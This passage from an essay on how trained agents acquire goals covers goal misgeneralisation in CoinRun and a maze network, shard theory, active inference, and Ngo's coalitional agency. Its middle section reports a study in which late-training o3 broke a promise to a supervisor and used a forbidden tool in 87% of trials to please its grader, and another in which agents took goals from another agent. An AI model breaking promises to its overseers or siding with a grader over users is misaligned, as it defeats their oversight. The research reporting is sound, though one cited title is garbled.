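The CoinRun agent had two trained components, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials, even though the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. So one training run had produced two different proxies for getting the coin.

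More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, and found that the agent could collect coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which ordinary training provably permits such proxies. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of up to 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A policy of always going to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may settle on it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes the mouse meets after training, and missing it loses at least 0.5, the same policy loses at least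 0.45 on average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend minimising a policy's maximum regret across mazes, where regret is its shortfall from the best policy. A policy within 0.02 of the optimum by this standard loses at most 0.02 on any mixture of mazes. The proof assumes that the designer can train in all the relevant mazes and has a correct reward for each. In their experiments, current regret-based methods reduced misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it.

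These results support Turner's point that training on a reward can produce a different goal. They don't show what a system would do if it understood its own training, because the CoinRun agent saw only pixels and had little chance of forming a concept of reward.

### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the argument into *shard theory*, an account of how human values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. In this account, a person's values consist of many shards, which make the person more likely to choose some plans and less likely to choose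 others.

Pope and Turner stated the theory in words. One simple way to write it is

$$a^*(c)=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i(c)\,b_i(a),$$

where $b_i(a)$ is shard $i$'s bid for action $a$, and $w_i(c)$ is how strongly the context $c$ activates the shard. If the weights never change, the sum is an ordinary utility function on actions. If they do, the agent may favour cheese over the corner in one maze and the corner over cheese in another. A utility function on whole histories could fit that behaviour too, so the theory's distinctive claim has to be about the mechanism inside the agent.

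Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such a mechanism in a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues could use three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. If the network were weighing the cheese against the effort of fetching it, the length of the route should matter, but not the straight-line distance through the walls. It looks more as though seeing cheese nearby triggered the network to pursue it.

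Halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both. They could often send the mouse to a spot they chose by changing a single activation out of 32,768. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it as well.

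The experiment shows that an engineer can partly redirect a trained goal without finding a utility function to edit. The result fits shard theory well, but it comes from one type of small network in one type of maze. Larger systems might combine their influences into something more unified.

### Whether language models seek reward

Language models, unlike the maze network, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has acknowledged that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the 2022 essay suggested, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. He still expects that reinforcement learning alone won't produce a system that pursues its reward signal for its own sake.

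Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have assumed that everyone else shared it.

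Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and even a fictional EU law, though the rise was weak or uncertain on some tests. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model. The results are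 therefore better evidence that o3's sensitivity grew than of its exact size.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that systems would not notice the reward used to train them. It doesn't settle Turner's claim, because the test can't distinguish a model that follows the grader for its own sake from one that does so as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, by a researcher who studied o3's reasoning, says that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

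Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several motivations that could fit training equally well. A model might want reward on the whole episode, a high return on each action, or to be the model that developers deploy. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the first two motivations lead to the same behaviour. A "kludge" of many narrower motivations could also fit. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* favours something closer to the kludge. It argues that the faults of current models look like reflexes, because they persist after the circumstances that made them useful are gone, whereas a model pursuing reward would adapt.

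A model's goal can also come from what it reads. Levine points out that in the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents took their goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

### Goals as probability distributions

In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, the same type of object as a belief. When a prediction fails, an agent can either revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction that the agent holds so firmly that it acts instead of revising it.

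Write $g(o)$ for the goal, and let $Q_\pi$ be the agent's predictions if it follows policy $\pi$. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*,

$$F(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{Q_\pi}[\ln g(o)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q_\pi}\bigl[D\bigl(Q_\pi(s\mid o)\,\|\,Q_\pi(s)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term is expected surprise, which is high when the agent expects observations that its goal makes improbable. The second subtracts the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state $s$. Without the second term, the agent maximises expected utility with $u(o)=\ln g(o)$.

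Suppose someone in a cold cabin has a goal that gives "warm" probability 0.9 and "cold" probability 0.1. Lighting the stove makes them warm with probability 0.8, so its expected surprise is $-0.8\ln0.9-0.2\ln0.1=0.545$. The only hidden state is whether the dry wood is in the shed or the cellar, which are equally likely. Looking for the wood would reveal where it is, which is worth $\ln2=0.693$ in information.

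| Move | Chance of warmth | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light the stove | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1.643 | 0 | 1.643 |
| Look for dry wood | 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.693 | 0.291 |

The person looks for the wood. Once they know where it is, they would learn nothing by looking again, so they light the stove. An ordinary utility maximiser would also make an effort to get information, but only if it expected to use what it learned.

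A well-known objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything. The usual answer is that the formula measures surprise against the goal. In a room that is certain to be cold, the person predicts perfectly but still has an expected surprise of $-\ln0.1=2.303$, because $g$ gives cold a probability of 0.1. A familiar dark room also offers nothing new to learn. This meets the objection, but whether the agent leaves the room then depends mostly on $g$. An agent whose goal gave darkness a high probability, and that had nothing to learn elsewhere, would stay.

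The translation $u=\ln g$ also hides some differences between the distribution $g$ and a utility function. Multiplying a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility by 2 changes no choices. Here, doubling the utilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.988 and 0.012. The stove then scores 0.89 and the search 1.08, so the person lights the stove first. The distribution therefore determines how much warmth is worth in units of information, which a utility function leaves open.

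The information term can make a certain good outcome less attractive than a gamble. Suppose the temperature itself is the hidden state, and the person will feel it accurately. Certain warmth has a surprise of 0.105 and gives them no information, so its expected free energy is 0.105. A 0.9 chance of warmth has an expected surprise of 0.325 and an expected information gain of 0.325, so its expected free energy is 0. Under the formula, the person should therefore prefer the gamble to certain warmth. No expected utility maximiser prefers a gamble to every one of its possible results. A designer who wants reliable warmth would have to put nearly all of $g$ on "warm" or leave out the information term.

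Like any goal defined over observations, $g$ gives the agent a reason to cover its camera, unless the designer defines $g$ over hidden states instead.

### Agents made of agents

In 2025 Richard Ngo argued that active inference leaves out conflict between goals within one agent. His alternative, *coalitional agency*, treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which is itself a coalition. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to a mind, a company and a country. Ngo's coalitions choose their own decision procedures, whereas the members of Wentworth's committees can only veto changes.

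Ngo starts with what happens when expected utility maximisers merge. John Harsanyi proved that if the merged agent also maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. If Alice's weight is larger, she gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, and a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for it, but the loser would have a reason to break the agreement.

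The example assumes that an extra slice of cake is worth the same however much one already has. If each person's utility is instead the square root of their share, equal weights give each of them half. Critics also pointed out that any agreement that can't be improved for both sides maximises some weighted sum, possibly with a coin toss to break ties. Ngo replied that real bargainers lie about their preferences and abandon deals that turn out badly. He therefore looks for procedures, such as "I cut, you choose", that each member does best by following honestly. The risk of lying and broken deals is a good reason for Alice and Bob not to merge into a single maximiser, but it matters less to a designer who builds all the subagents and can inspect them.

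Ngo's other starting point is an active inference agent, in which he treats each roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a subagent. The subagents would bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He suggests a random ballot, where each subagent's favourite wins with a probability equal to that subagent's share of the vote. Suppose two subagents have equal shares, and one wants a concert while the other wants a museum. Each values its own choice at 1, the other's at 0 and a film at 0.8. If they vote for their favourites, each gets an expected 0.5, but if both switch to the film, each gets 0.8. Ngo acknowledges the weakness that subagents can win concessions by starting from extreme positions.

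The coalition's beliefs would be the market's prices, and its goal would be the probability distribution that the vote produces. Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers that bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this system. He has no proof and describes the work as vague and tentative.

*Hierarchical Agency* offers a useful test for any such theory: objects at every level should have the same type. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo's proposal would pass if the market and the vote behave like beliefs and goals. Harsanyi's weighted sum passes, since adding utility functions gives another utility function. It also accounts for how strongly each member feels, which a ballot listing only favourites can't do unless the members bargain.

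### Goal-models

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, February 2026) proposes that a goal is a different type of object, a *goal-model*. This is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. We can then describe the distance between a belief and a goal, and movement towards the goal.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A typical utility function scores every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, includes how the parts fit together, but it may provide no sensible way to score a bad cathedral, let alone a world without cathedrals. Ngo compares the architect to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

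This seems a fair description of much skilled work. It might also help in an ontological crisis, when an agent's concepts change. A commenter suggests that a goal-model would record why its parts matter, and that the agent could use this record to repair its goal.

Distance to a target is much less helpful for choices under risk. Suppose one guidance system always misses by 3 metres, and another hits exactly with probability 0.8 and otherwise misses by 10. The second has the smaller average miss (2 metres against 3), but the first has the smaller average squared miss (9 against 20). To say which system is better, someone has to decide how much worse a miss of 10 metres is than a miss of 3, and a utility function records such decisions. Ngo thinks that asking an architect to compare chances of different cathedrals "feels like the wrong question", but whoever pays for the cathedral may still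 have to make that comparison.

Ngo accepts that an agent far from its goal, such as a student who wants to run a large company, must first select a plan. He suggests that people select plans by protecting an identity, such as "I'm successful". This may explain where their criteria come from, but an identity doesn't specify what chance of failure to accept.

Goal-models also lack a formal definition. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is. He doubts that a distribution over observations is enough, since it leaves out how the partial models inside an agent reach agreement.

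A commenter on Ngo's essay describes an existing system that comes close to a simple goal-model, the *decision transformer*. It learns to predict records of play, then chooses moves by predicting what a player who went on to win would do. It has no utility function and often plays decently, but it doesn't reliably pick the best move. Suppose that players in the records choose move A in 90 per cent of games and win half of those, and choose move B in the other 10 per cent and always win. Then $0.45/(0.45+0.10)$, or about 82 per cent, of the winners played A, so a system that imitates winners will usually play A even though B is the better move. *On Goal-Models* gives no rule for turning a goal-model into actions, so it is unclear whether Ngo's agents would make the same mistake.
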